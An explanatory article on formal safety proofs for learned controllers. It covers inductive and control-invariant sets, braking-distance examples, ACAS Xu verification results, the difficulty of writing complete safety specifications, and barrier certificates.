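# Formal safety specifications for learned controllers and the gradual expansion of verified safe states

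## What a safety proof for a learned controller consists of

A learned controller is a rule for choosing actions that a computer learns from data or practice, rather than one an engineer writes by hand. Most are neural networks, functions with thousands or millions of numbers that training adjusts. They steer cars, balance robots and fly drones. A reviewer cannot tell from reading the network whether a car will stop in time. A safety proof is a mathematical argument that the car will stop in time, or at least that it can, from every starting point in a stated set. The proof holds only for a specific written requirement and a specific mathematical model of the machine and its surroundings.

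The *state* of a system is the list of quantities that describe it at one moment. For a car on a straight road, position and speed may be enough, while a drone also needs tilt and rotation. A *controller*, also called a policy, takes the current state (or a sensor reading that stands in for it) and returns an action, such as a braking force. The action changes the state, and the new state is the controller's next input. The controller and machine together form the *closed loop*. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) writes the closed loop as a single function. If the machine moves from state x to f(x, u) under action u, and the controller picks u = π(x), then the closed loop moves x to g(x) = f(x, π(x)). Applying g repeatedly gives all later states.

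A *safety specification* is a formal statement of which states or behaviours must never occur. It covers only harm, so a car that never leaves the garage meets most safety specifications; reaching a destination is a separate requirement. The specification applies to the closed loop of controller and environment, because a collision results from a series of actions and their effects. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of an automated drug-delivery system, likewise points out that tools that examine a network in isolation cannot establish that the system stays safe over time.

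Engineers train most learned controllers by reinforcement learning or imitation learning. In reinforcement learning, the controller acts and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the network so that it more often picks actions that led to high total reward. In imitation learning, an expert supplies recorded pairs of state and action, and training adjusts the network until its outputs resemble the expert's. Reinforcement learning typically takes millions of trials. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (Song, Wang and Yang, 2026) explains that engineers prefer to run them on a simulated machine because so much practice could damage a real one and a half-trained controller may do something dangerous. Both methods improve average performance over the situations that came up in training, but neither produces a proof about how the controller will behave in other situations.

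The gap can be very large. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a network to follow another car in a simulator where the car ahead seldom braked hard. They then ran it 1,000 times behind a car that made an emergency stop, always starting from a point where timely braking would have prevented a collision. The network crashed in 996 runs.

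### A car, a wall and a stopping distance

Suppose a car drives straight at a wall. Its state is the pair (d, v), where d is the distance to the wall in metres and v is the speed towards it in metres per second. It can brake at up to b = 5 m/s². The specification is that d never falls below 0.

Under full braking the car covers v²/(2b) metres before it stops. At 10 m/s that is 100/10, or 10 metres; at 20 m/s it is 40. In the state d = 5, v = 10, the specification holds, since there are five metres of clear road, but the car can no longer avoid the wall. Under full braking it hits the wall after about 0.6 seconds, still moving at about 7 m/s, and any gentler action brings it there sooner and faster. Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state. Derajić (2026) works through the same example for a robot in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*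 and draws the general lesson that whether a state is safe depends on speed and braking power as well as distance to an obstacle.

We can instead use the set of states with d ≥ v²/(2b). The margin, d − v²/(2b), is the road left over after an emergency stop. A car that starts with a margin of zero or more can keep it at zero or more forever. The proof is by induction. It shows that the claim holds at the start, and that if it holds at any moment, it also holds at the next.

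We can check whether the starting state is in the set by calculating its margin. A car at d = 30, v = 10 has a margin of 20 metres, so it is in the set. A car at d = 5, v = 10 has a margin of −5 metres, so it is outside the set and the proof does not cover it.

For the step, suppose the margin is zero or more now and the controller acts once every T seconds. If it brakes fully, the car travels vT − bT²/2 metres and its speed drops to v − bT. The stopping distance therefore drops from v²/(2b) to (v − bT)²/(2b), a decrease of vT − bT²/2. This equals the distance travelled, so the margin does not change. If the car stops before the T seconds are up, the margin is the gap that remains in front of it. In both cases the margin is still zero or more, so the car is still in the set.

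Every state in the set has d ≥ 0, so the car never hits the wall, however long it drives. The last step of the proof is to take the new state as the new start, and then, as Song and colleagues write, "the induction can go on forever".

A set of states is *control-invariant* if, from every state in it, at least one available action keeps the system in the set, but a network may take a different action. At d = 12, v = 10, the margin is 2 metres and coasting uses up 10 metres a second, so the car can coast for 0.2 seconds before it must brake. If the network coasts for half a second, the car leaves the set. To prove a particular network safe, one has to show that its actions never take the system out of the set. An *inductive invariant* is a set of permitted states that contains the starting states and that no step of the closed loop leaves. Where nobody can prove that a set is an inductive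 invariant for the network, the control-invariant set is still useful, because a second component can override the network before the system leaves the set.

Published proofs for more realistic vehicles use the same idea. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) and *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) both use the stopping distance as their invariant for stationary obstacles. For a moving car ahead, Prebet and colleagues require that the two cars would still be more than a car's length apart if both braked to a halt. They assume the worst case, in which the car ahead brakes as hard as any car can and the following car brakes only as hard as it is guaranteed to be able to. The required gap also includes the distance the following car travels before its controller can next act.

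### Acceptable, permitted and verified states

The example involves three sets of states that are easy to confuse. The *permitted states* are those the written specification allows, here every state with d ≥ 0, including doomed ones. The *verified safe set* contains the states from which a proof shows that the system can stay within the permitted states, here those with d ≥ v²/(2b). The *acceptable states* are those the people concerned would regard as safe, whether or not anyone has written them down.

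| State | Permitted? | In the verified safe set? | Acceptable to the people concerned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 30, v = 10 | yes | yes | yes |
| d = 5, v = 10 | yes | no | no |
| d = 10, v = 10, with passengers standing in the aisle | yes | yes, if the vehicle brakes fully at once | probably not |
| d = −0.01, v = 0, a van pressing its rubber buffer against a loading bay | no | no | yes |

A correct proof guarantees that the verified safe set lies inside the permitted states, but it does not establish how either set relates to the acceptable states. The specification is too loose in the example of the standing passengers and too strict in the example of the van, and a person has to notice either kind of error.

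There is usually a mathematical gap as well, between the verified safe set and the largest set within which some controller could keep the system. For the car, the stopping-distance set is that largest set, but for machines with more variables one can rarely write it down. Derajić puts the practical limit of the standard method, which divides the state space into a grid, at roughly five or six state variables. The verified safe set is then whatever part of the largest set someone has managed to prove safe.

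### The four ingredients

A proof like the one above needs a specification, a model of the dynamics, an invariant and a checker. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) lists three inputs (a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to prove) and a verifier that outputs yes or no, usually with a counterexample for a no. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) lists a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. Neither list has the invariant as a separate item, but it is separate here because finding one is often the hardest part and because it determines which starting states the proof covers.

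The **specification** for the car is a single inequality. Few real ones are so short.

The **model of the dynamics** describes how actions change the state. For the car, d shrinks at rate v, and braking reduces v at up to 5 m/s². On a wet road where the brakes manage only 3 m/s², the car needs nearly 17 metres to stop from 10 m/s, and the proof for b = 5 no longer applies. Other modelling errors can be harder to spot. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) gives a model that lets the obstacle take a new position in each round but discards every case in which the obstacle is closer than the car's minimum braking distance. The obstacle in the model therefore never gets too close, and a controller that does not brake in time still passes a formally correct proof. Prebet and colleagues found a mismatch between the written description of their driving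 task and the simulator supplied with it. In the description, "brake" always slows a moving car, but in the simulator's supplied configuration it lowered a target speed by one notch, so a car doing 10 with a target of 20 would get a new target of 15 and speed up.

The **invariant** makes it possible to guarantee safety for unlimited time with a finite amount of work. The proof only has to show that the invariant holds at the start and that every step preserves it. An alternative is to compute every state the system could reach after one step, then after two, and so on. Each round adds some approximation error and the errors compound, which is why *Vancomycert* describes this method as limited to finite time spans.

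The **checker** confirms that the step holds. For the car, school algebra is enough. With a neural network in the loop, the algebra is too long to do by hand, so software does it. The software can return "true", "false" or "unknown". *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a checker as *sound* if everything it reports as true is true, and *complete* if it reports every true statement as true. Safety depends on soundness. Incompleteness only makes the set of verified states smaller, since an engineer can leave out the states for which the checker returned "unknown".

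A sound checker typically works on boxes of states. One box might contain all states with d between 30 and 31 and v between 9 and 10. If the network may brake at anything from 0 to 5 m/s² over the next tenth of a second, the worst possible result is d = 29, v = 10, with a margin of 19 metres, so the step holds for all the infinitely many states in the box. The computed range may be wider than the true one but never narrower. Near the edge of the set, ranges this crude can't prove that the step holds, so the checker has to account for what the network does there. The program that Li and colleagues describe splits any undecided box into smaller ones and tries again.

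Testing does not provide such coverage. After the 996 crashes, Prebet and colleagues included frequent emergency stops when they trained a second network, which then completed 1,000 test runs without a collision. A checker then found 11,059 regions of states in which the network's choice could violate the safety condition. Simulations that started from those regions, with the car ahead braking hard, produced 8,713 crashes.

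A checker's soundness depends on its assumptions about arithmetic. Checkers usually model the network as an exact mathematical function, but a computer runs it with rounded numbers. Szász and colleagues prove that a guarantee for the exact function does not necessarily hold for the running program.

A *Lipschitz bound* limits how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. It is another way to extend results from a few tested states to all the states between them. Checks at sampled states alone guarantee nothing about the states in between, as Derajić notes of learned safety functions. Suppose someone has tested a network at a speed of 10 m/s and at every half metre of distance, and its braking command can change by at most 2 m/s² per metre. Any distance between two tested ones is within 0.25 metres of one of them, so the command there differs from the tested command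 by at most 0.5 m/s², an error that a proof can allow for.

The same technique applies to the physical world. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) contains a braking proof in which the brakes lose an unknown amount of deceleration that varies with position, as they might on a downhill slope. If the loss could be as much as 2 m/s² anywhere on the road, the car can count on only 3 m/s² of its full 5 m/s² and needs 16.7 metres to stop from 10 m/s. If the car measures a loss of 0.2 m/s² at its current position, and the loss can grow by at most 0.05 m/s² per metre, the loss stays below about 1.04 m/s² over those 16.7 metres. The car can then count on almost 4 m/s² and needs about 12.6 metres.

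### Starting small

The slope example illustrates the central idea of the field, which is to prove safety for a small set of states first and enlarge the set as knowledge grows. Suppose the carmaker guarantees only that the brakes deliver at least 2.5 m/s². The provable set is then d ≥ v²/5, so at 10 m/s the car must keep at least 20 metres from the wall. If brake tests later establish at least 4 m/s², the required distance falls to 12.5 metres. A car travelling at 10 m/s, 15 metres from the wall, is outside the first set but inside the second, even though the car itself has not changed. The first set was still safe, because stronger brakes than expected only add to the margin.

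A safe set can also be found by working from the outside in. The textbook algorithm starts with all the permitted states and repeatedly deletes those from which no action leads back into the remaining set. *Failure-Aware Iterative Learning of State-Control Invariant Sets* (Amine, Kokolakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method that needs no model of the dynamics and makes each deletion after an observed failure. It proves that, for linear systems, the set shrinks to the largest possible safe set. Until the process ends, however, the set still contains states from which failure is unavoidable. With a controller that acts every tenth of a second, the textbook algorithm keeps the state d = 5, v = 10 through five rounds of deletion and removes it only in the sixth. This does no harm in a computation, but learning the deletions from failures is harder to justify with a real car and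 a real wall. In that case, it is better to accept a slow start with a set that is safe at every stage of its growth.

Engineers can prove more about a fixed specification by taking measurements, and they can also change the specification itself in response to feedback from people. A cautious engineer might start with "d never falls below 2" and then hear from drivers that half a metre is close enough to park. Lowering the limit to 0.5 permits states 1.5 metres closer to the wall, and once someone has redone the proof, the car may drive that much closer at every speed.

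## Why a complete safety specification is hard to write

Lowering the car's limit from 2 metres to 0.5 was easy because the specification was a single inequality about a distance the car can measure. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* calls writing such specifications routine in the design of automatic controllers. Writing a specification gets harder when a controller has to recognise things through a camera, share the road with people, or meet requirements that nobody has expressed in numbers. Seshia and colleagues discuss several of these difficulties using the example of an automatic emergency brake. A camera films the road, a neural network finds vehicles and pedestrians in the images, and a controller brakes when one of them is too close.

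### Defining a pedestrian

Proving that the network in the emergency brake is correct requires a formal definition of a pedestrian in terms of the network's input. The input is a colour picture of 1,000 by 600 pixels, or 1.8 million numbers between 0 and 255, and nobody can write down which combinations show a pedestrian. A definition in words, such as "a person on foot", doesn't specify what a person looks like in heavy rain or behind a pram. Seshia and colleagues call writing the formal definition "extremely difficult, if not impossible".

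In practice, engineers use labelled data, meaning pictures in which people have marked the pedestrians. The labels give the right answer only for those pictures, but a formal specification has to cover every picture the camera could take.

As a remedy, Seshia and colleagues propose specifying the behaviour of the whole vehicle first, for example that it keeps a minimum distance from every object, and then working out what the network must do to make that possible. The car from the previous section brakes at 5 m/s² and acts every tenth of a second. At 20 m/s it needs 40 metres to stop and may travel another 2 metres before its next chance to brake, so the network has to report an obstacle by the time it is 42 metres away. At 10 m/s, 11 metres is enough. Many of the network's mistakes then do not matter to the proof. If the network overlooks a pedestrian at 60 metres but reports her at 45,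 a car travelling at 20 m/s can still stop in time.

This specifies the network only partially, and it still uses the word "obstacle", which has to be defined. If the car should brake for a child but not for a plastic bag, something has to tell the two apart, which is a smaller version of the same definition problem. The engineer can avoid this by having the car brake for both, but passengers will then experience unnecessary emergency stops.

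### Ten properties of a collision-avoidance system

A system can be unsafe even when engineers have specified one of its components precisely and proved that the component meets the specification. The best-studied example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It belongs to the ACAS X family, which is planned to replace the system on today's airliners.

Once a second, ACAS Xu takes in seven quantities: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the intruder's relative heading, both speeds, the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It returns one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", which requires no turn, or a turn to the left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees a second. The original design looked up each advisory in a table that took up more than 2 GB, a lot for certified aircraft computers. The developers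 therefore trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Each network has 300 neurons, and all 45 together need less than 3 MB.

*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a program that could prove statements about networks of this size and tried it on ten properties. Each property concerns a single run of a network and has the form "for all inputs in this range, the output meets this condition". One property is that a network never returns "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. The program proved this for all 42 networks it tested. Another is that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score of the five advisories when the intruder is distant and much slower. This property failed on 35 of 36 networks. The researchers decided the behaviour was acceptable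 because the networks strongly tend to repeat the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. If they were right, the specification was too strict.

The ten properties became a standard test for verification software. In 2017 the program needed about four and a half days of computing to prove one of them for 41 networks. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the competing programs solved most of the ACAS Xu problems in seconds.

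Each of the ten properties covers a single advisory, but a collision results from a series of them. The property about an intruder directly ahead requires the system to order a turn, but the turn could still be in the wrong direction or come too late.

### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the closed loop of networks and aircraft. They defined a near-collision as a state in which the aircraft have no vertical separation and are less than 500 feet (about 150 metres) apart horizontally. They also added a step that rounds positions, speeds and headings before the network receives them. Rounding leaves a finite number of possible inputs, so a computer can run the network on each one instead of analysing its neurons.

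Their method, backward reachability, starts from the near-collisions and looks for ways of getting there:

1. Divide the near-collision states into small cells according to position, speed, heading and last advisory. The coarsest division has 1,267,200 cells.
2. For one cell, calculate where the aircraft could have been a second earlier. The last advisory fixes the rate of turn, so the calculation is exact.
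3. Run the networks on every rounded state in that earlier set, and keep the states for which they do return the advisory in question. The aircraft cannot have come from any of the other states.
4. Repeat from the states that remain, going back one second each time.

If no states remain, no flight leads to that cell. If the search reaches a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km) apart, beyond the system's range, it has found a complete flight from an ordinary start to a near-collision.

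Bak and Tran assumed, in the system's favour, that sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows every advisory exactly and immediately, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. A proof under these assumptions would not cover many real situations, but a collision under them is strong evidence against the system.

The search usually found near-collisions in less than a minute. They still happened when Bak and Tran replayed them with the original networks, without rounding. In one, a slow aircraft starts to turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, and the two still nearly collide. In another, an intruder comes from behind on a straight course that the aircraft is already leaving, and the system turns the aircraft back into the intruder's path. Bak and Tran find the second case particularly worrying. Developers often judge such systems by simulating many encounters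 and comparing how many near-collisions happen with and without the system. A system can do well on that measure and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

Many of the failures involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried again with narrower ranges of speed.

| Speed of own aircraft (ft/s) | Speed of intruder (ft/s) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1,200 | 0 to 1,200 | near-collisions, also without rounding |
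| 950 to 1,000 | 0 to 1,200 | near-collision at 964.1 ft/s, also without rounding |
| 1,000 to 1,200 | 0 to 1,200 | proved safe with rounding (3.7 million cases, about 32 minutes) |
| 200 | 185 | proved safe with rounding (38,400 cells, about one minute) |

The proof for speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (about 1,100 to 1,300 km/h) would cover few flights by unmanned aircraft, because those speeds are close to the speed of sound. Both proofs hold only for the system with the rounding step, so an operator would have to build that step into the aircraft to get the guarantee. Bak and Tran also checked for near-collisions only once a second. At 1,200 feet per second, an aircraft travels more than twice the 500-foot limit between checks, so a full proof would also have to account for what happens between them.

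Simulation would have been a poor substitute for the backward search. Bak and Tran found about 17 near-collisions on average in 1.5 million random encounters at equal altitude, but only one in about 21 million encounters when the vertical separation was shrinking. In 150 million encounters of the latter kind, they found no near-collision in which the own aircraft flew faster than 343 feet per second, although the backward search had found one at 964.1 feet per second.

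A single-step property can establish safety if it comes from a proof about the whole system. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, derived such a property for the networks of a vertical version, which advises pilots to climb or descend. They started from an existing proof that a range of manoeuvres avoids collisions for unlimited time, and required the network to choose one of those manoeuvres in every state of the proof's invariant. For intruders in level flight, and excluding "clear of conflict" advisories, the networks met this requirement when the previous advisory was "do not climb" or "do not descend", but failed it for the six other previous advisories. In one failure, the system reverses a climb into a descent, and a near-collision follows six seconds later.

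Another option is to use the original table as the specification. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, do this for two simplified, open-source versions of the system. They run the network on every entry of the table and store the entries it gets wrong in a second, smaller table, which then overrides the network. Their best networks reproduce at least 97% of the entries, and with the overrides the combined system is "100% correct", meaning that it agrees with the table at the points the table lists. Any bad advisory in the table passes into the combined system, which is somewhat worrying because Teuber and colleagues note that earlier work had found the original proposal for ACAS X unsafe.

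### The behaviour of other people

A safety proof also needs a specification of the surroundings. Bak and Tran assume that the intruder flies straight, but a real one may turn. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, criticise earlier analyses for assuming severe restrictions on the intruder's manoeuvres. Some restriction is needed, however, because, as Bak and Tran point out, the system cannot be safe against a faster intruder that is trying to collide. Whoever writes the specification has to decide how much manoeuvring to allow, and the proof does not cover an intruder that does more.

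On a road, the designer may not know how many other people and vehicles there are, let alone what they intend to do. Verification usually handles this uncertainty by allowing for every behaviour within broad limits. For example, a pedestrian standing 1.5 metres from the lane who might run into it at 3 m/s could be in front of the car in half a second. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² can stop in that time only if it is travelling at 2.5 m/s (9 km/h) or less, so it could be proved safe only if it passed every occupied pavement that slowly. Seshia and colleagues warn that assumptions this broad produce so many false alarms that verification becomes useless in practice. They suggest using probabilities where data can support them, but these probabilities are estimates, and the proof has to allow for errors in them.

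They also suggest using software to identify which assumptions about the surroundings a proof depends on, so that the vehicle can monitor those assumptions while driving. If the proof assumes that nobody nearby moves faster than 3 m/s, the vehicle can slow down when it detects a sprinter. In 2020 they described this as feasible in very simple cases.

### Traffic law as a specification

Translating traffic law into a formal safety specification can require details that the law does not give. German traffic regulations say that a driver must generally keep far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop safely even if it brakes suddenly. *SanDRA* (2025), a system that checks driving manoeuvres chosen by a language model, uses a formal version of this rule. The formula needs a figure for how hard each car can brake, and the regulation gives neither. If both cars travel at 30 m/s and the rear car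 can brake at 6 m/s², the gap has to be about 19 metres when the front car can brake at 8 m/s² and 30 metres when it can brake at 10 m/s², before any allowance for reaction time. The word "generally" also has to be made precise, because a formula must state when the exceptions apply.

Some legal terms have no fixed meaning. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) points out that leaving terms undefined keeps the law flexible and lets it develop. A formula fixes one interpretation, so the paper does not claim that a vehicle that satisfies its formalised rules also complies with the law.

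Duties also vary with place, date and circumstances. A speed limit may differ between two cities in the same country, and whether a left turn is legal can depend on signals, road markings and right of way together. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) divided five Chinese legal documents into 310 provisions and found 896 combinations of circumstances in 5,897 recorded traffic scenarios. They think that having experts write all the rules in formal logic takes too much labour, and that the rules would be too expensive to maintain as the law changes. So they use a language model to derive the requirements, which introduces other errors.

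The recent violations they list include one in which a driverless Waymo taxi reportedly stopped illegally, blocked a road and hindered emergency crews. A specification that only forbids collisions would permit the stationary taxi's state, even though the emergency crews presumably found it unacceptable.

Rules can also conflict, as when a driver has to cross a solid line to get around an obstacle. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025), a survey of formalised traffic rules, describes "rulebooks" that rank rules by importance, so that the vehicle breaks a minor rule when it would otherwise break a major one. It also describes logics that measure the margin by which a vehicle satisfies or violates a rule. For the rule "always stay at least 2 metres away", the measure is the smallest distance in metres during the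 trip, minus 2. A trip with a smallest distance of 5 metres scores 3, and one with a smallest distance of 1.5 metres scores −0.5.

Seshia and colleagues recommend combining specifications that are either true or false with specifications that give a number. This makes conflicts between requirements easier to express, but people still have to choose the ranking and the weights. If "keep 1.5 metres from cyclists" strictly outranks "stay in your lane", the car will cross the line to gain a single centimetre of clearance. If the two rules are weighted instead, someone has to decide how many centimetres of extra clearance justify crossing the line.

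### Disagreement about what is safe

People who agree that automated vehicles must be safe can mean different things by "safe". *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) examines regulation at UN and EU level and in Germany and the UK. Engineering standards define safety as the absence of unreasonable or unacceptable risk, which allows some risk to remain. In everyday speech and some legal usage, safety tends to mean no risk at all. To meet that absolute standard, a vehicle would have to be so cautious that it provided little mobility. People also disagree about what counts as harm, for example whether it is limited to injury and damage or includes breaking the law or leaving people unable to travel.

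The UN regulation on automated driving and the corresponding EU act treat a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than that of a manual vehicle driven competently and carefully. This standard compares overall risk and does not translate into a list of forbidden states. A proof that a car always keeps its distance from other vehicles is useful evidence for a regulator, but it does not show that the car's overall risk is low enough.

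Seshia and colleagues propose "specification mining", in which software infers a specification from recorded behaviour or demonstrations, for requirements that people find hard to put into words. It can help when drivers can show what they find acceptable but cannot write a formula for it. But the records are ambiguous. If drivers always stay 2 metres from a wall, software cannot tell from that alone whether 1 metre would be dangerous or just unusual. When several groups have a say, someone must also decide whose behaviour counts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists specifying desired behaviour, for one stakeholder and for many, as an open research area.

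### Errors in the specifications of verified software

Specifications can be wrong or incomplete even for ordinary software, which has no pedestrians to recognise and no physical dynamics to model. *MutDafny* (2025) cites a study by Fonseca and colleagues that found 16 faults in three formally verified distributed systems (programs that run across several computers). Some of the faults came from wrong or incomplete specifications. *DafnyCert* (2026) adds that Fonseca and colleagues disabled a function that removes duplicate requests, and the program still passed verification. A later tool, IronSpec, found ten specification errors in six verified systems written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Each error would have let an incorrect program pass.

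*Vero* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can build verified software, audited its own specifications and found similar problems. Two specifications contradicted each other, so no program could satisfy both. Seven others lacked a condition on the inputs and were false as written. The auditors were AI systems. Of 38 cases, Claude Opus 4.8 found 33 and Codex found 30, and each missed some that the other caught.

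Faults also occur in software that the proof assumes is correct. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), a programmer tested a verified compression program with automatically generated inputs and found a memory error in the runtime of Lean, the language of the proof. The proof did not cover the runtime. Weissenbacher (2026) emphasises that the test found no memory errors in the application code itself in 105 million runs. The programmer also found a way to make the program unavailable, and attributed this to a missing specification.

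Verification may still be worth the effort, but a passed proof is weak evidence that the specification is complete, because the checker doesn't test for completeness.

### Withholding specifications from designers

One way to look for omissions in a specification is to test the finished system against requirements that its designers have not seen. Critch and Krueger propose this in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). They compare it to testing an image classifier on pictures that were not used to train it, because a good score on the training pictures may only mean that the classifier has adapted to them. Similarly, designers who can run every official check throughout development may fix whatever the checks detect and overlook everything else. Specifications that stay hidden until the end provide an independent test of the system and of how carefully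 the designers worked. Critch and Krueger connect this with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For very high stakes, they think some criteria should always stay hidden and inform the final decision on deployment.

The comparison with test pictures is only partly right. A classifier can do well on its training pictures and badly on new ones, but a controller that provably meets a specification meets it in every state the proof covers, even if its designers knew the specification in advance. Designers can still overfit to the list of specifications by neglecting requirements that are missing from it. For example, a team that had worked only towards the ten ACAS Xu properties could have proved all of them and still had an aircraft that turned into an intruder's path. The closed-loop requirement that Bak and Tran applied five years later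 was never secret, but it served the purpose that Critch and Krueger intend for a withheld specification.

There are still good reasons to publish a specification. Designers cannot build to a requirement they do not know, and companies need legal certainty about what a regulator will demand. Specifications also contain errors, and outsiders can find them only if the specification is public. If the mistaken "clear of conflict" property had been a secret test, 35 networks would have failed it for behaviour that the researchers judged harmless, and the designers would have had little chance to object. A secret test also becomes less effective with use, because designers learn something about its contents from every failure.

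A reasonable compromise is to publish every requirement the system must satisfy but withhold some additional checks for use in deciding whether to deploy it. These checks might test a particular chain of events or a system-level consequence of the published rules. An independent body could review the hidden checks for errors beforehand and publish each one when it is no longer needed.

### Starting with a narrow specification

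A proof of safety covers only the requirements in its specification. If nobody has written down that a taxi must not block an ambulance, that requirement will not be checked, and a faster computer or a better checker will not help. Hidden tests and audits find some omissions, but nobody can know whether any remain.

When a specification is too strict, somebody usually notices in ordinary use, as when a van stops short of the loading bay and the driver complains, but the first sign that a specification is too loose may be an injury. This is a reason to start with a specification that is stricter than it needs to be, in conditions limited enough for people to examine closely, and to relax it as they learn which restrictions are unnecessary.

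A narrow start also limits the damage from things the specification leaves out. A rule about distance and speed cannot directly protect passengers standing in the aisle of a bus, because neither variable shows whether they are there. But a bus limited to 2 m/s can stop within 2 metres while braking at a gentle 1 m/s², and standing passengers are unlikely to fall. Before the operator raises the limit, someone has to identify the hazards that the low speed reduced, which may mean adding a variable to the specification. The existing proof remains valid at speeds up to 2 m/s, but higher speeds need a new proof.

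## Inductive invariants and the functions that certify them

A proof for higher speeds needs a new invariant. Except in simple cases such as the car and the wall, engineers either compute the invariant state by state or look for a function whose values mark its boundary.

An inductive invariant can be as simple as a number being even. *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher* (Stan, Pommellet and Jacquot, 2026) gives the example of a track with an even number of squares and a token at each end. At every step both tokens move in opposite directions, and they must never land on the same square. They could do so only if exactly one empty square lay between them. The number of empty squares between them starts even and stays even after every step, so it is never one. The positions with an even gap therefore form an inductive invariant, which proves safety for tracks of every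 length. This set also includes positions the tokens never reach, such as both tokens side by side at one end of a long track, but these don't affect the proof.

### Deleting doomed states

The textbook deletion algorithm, which finds the largest control-invariant set, has a compact mathematical form. For any set of states Ω, let Pre(Ω) be the states from which at least one available action leads into Ω in one step. Amine and colleagues write the algorithm as a recursion:

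Ω₀ = all permitted states

Ωₖ₊₁ = Ωₖ ∩ Pre(Ωₖ)

Each round keeps only those states from which the system can still be inside the previous round's set one step later.

Suppose a simplified car is d squares from a wall and moves v squares per step, where d is between 0 and 6 and v is between 0 and 3. In each step, the car first moves forward v squares and then changes its speed by at most 1. All 28 combinations of d and v are permitted, and the car crashes if d falls below 0.

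1. The first round deletes the six states in which the very next move hits the wall, such as d = 2, v = 3.
2. The second round deletes three more. From d = 4, v = 3, for example, the car moves to d = 1 and can slow to 2 at best, and the first round has already deleted d = 1, v = 2.
3. The third round deletes d = 5, v = 3, because the best next state is d = 2, v = 2, which went in the second round.
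4. The fourth round deletes nothing, so the algorithm stops.

The table shows the round in which each state disappears.

| Speed | d = 0 | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 | d = 4 | d = 5 | d = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 1 | 1 | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | safe |

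The 18 remaining states are those with d ≥ v(v + 1)/2, which is the stopping distance on this grid. They form a control-invariant set because, in the last round, each of them had an action that leads back into the set. No control-invariant set can be larger, because every state in such a set has an action that leads back into it, so no round deletes any of them.

On a finite grid the deletions must end, but with continuous quantities they may not. Suppose the state is a single number x that has to stay between −10 and 10, and each step doubles x and then adds an action u between −1 and 1. The first round leaves the states between −5.5 and 5.5, and later rounds shrink the limit to 3.25, then 2.125, and on toward 1 without reaching it. Amine and colleagues state that the recursion ends after finitely many rounds for linear systems with flat-sided constraints. This example is such a system,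 so the statement needs further conditions. After three rounds the set still contains states from which no actions can keep x within its limits. From x = 1.5, for example, even the strongest correction at every step gives 2, 3, 5, 9 and then 17.

The same operation can also enlarge a set that is already control-invariant. Adding every permitted state from which some action leads into the set produces a larger set that is also control-invariant. For the car on the grid, we can start from the seven stationary states, and three rounds add six, four and one states to give the same 18. In the doubling example, the single state x = 0 grows to a range with limits of 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. With this method, an engineer can stop after any round and have a safe set, though it may be smaller than the largest one.

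In either direction, the algorithm needs an accurate model of the dynamics and a way to store the sets. With a grid, each additional state variable multiplies the number of cells.

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate describes the boundary of the invariant with a function, so that nobody has to list the states. It applies to a system whose controller is already fixed. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, a survey of the field, give the conditions for a function B that assigns a number to every state:

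1. B is zero or less at every starting state.
2. B is greater than zero at every forbidden state.
3. B never increases as the closed loop runs. In discrete steps, this means B(g(x)) ≤ B(x), where g(x) is the state after x.

B starts at zero or below and never increases, so it never becomes positive. B is positive in every forbidden state, so the system never reaches one.

The third condition is stricter than safety requires. In the car example with brakes of b = 5 m/s², the natural choice for B is the margin with its sign reversed, B = v²/(2b) − d. Full braking keeps B constant, but coasting at 10 m/s raises it by 10 every second. This B can certify only a controller that always brakes fully, even half a kilometre from the wall. A controller that coasts at 10 m/s until the wall is 15 metres away and then brakes fully is safe, but it fails the third condition. The condition makes every level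 of B a separate barrier, so a car that starts with a 300-metre margin must keep that entire margin.

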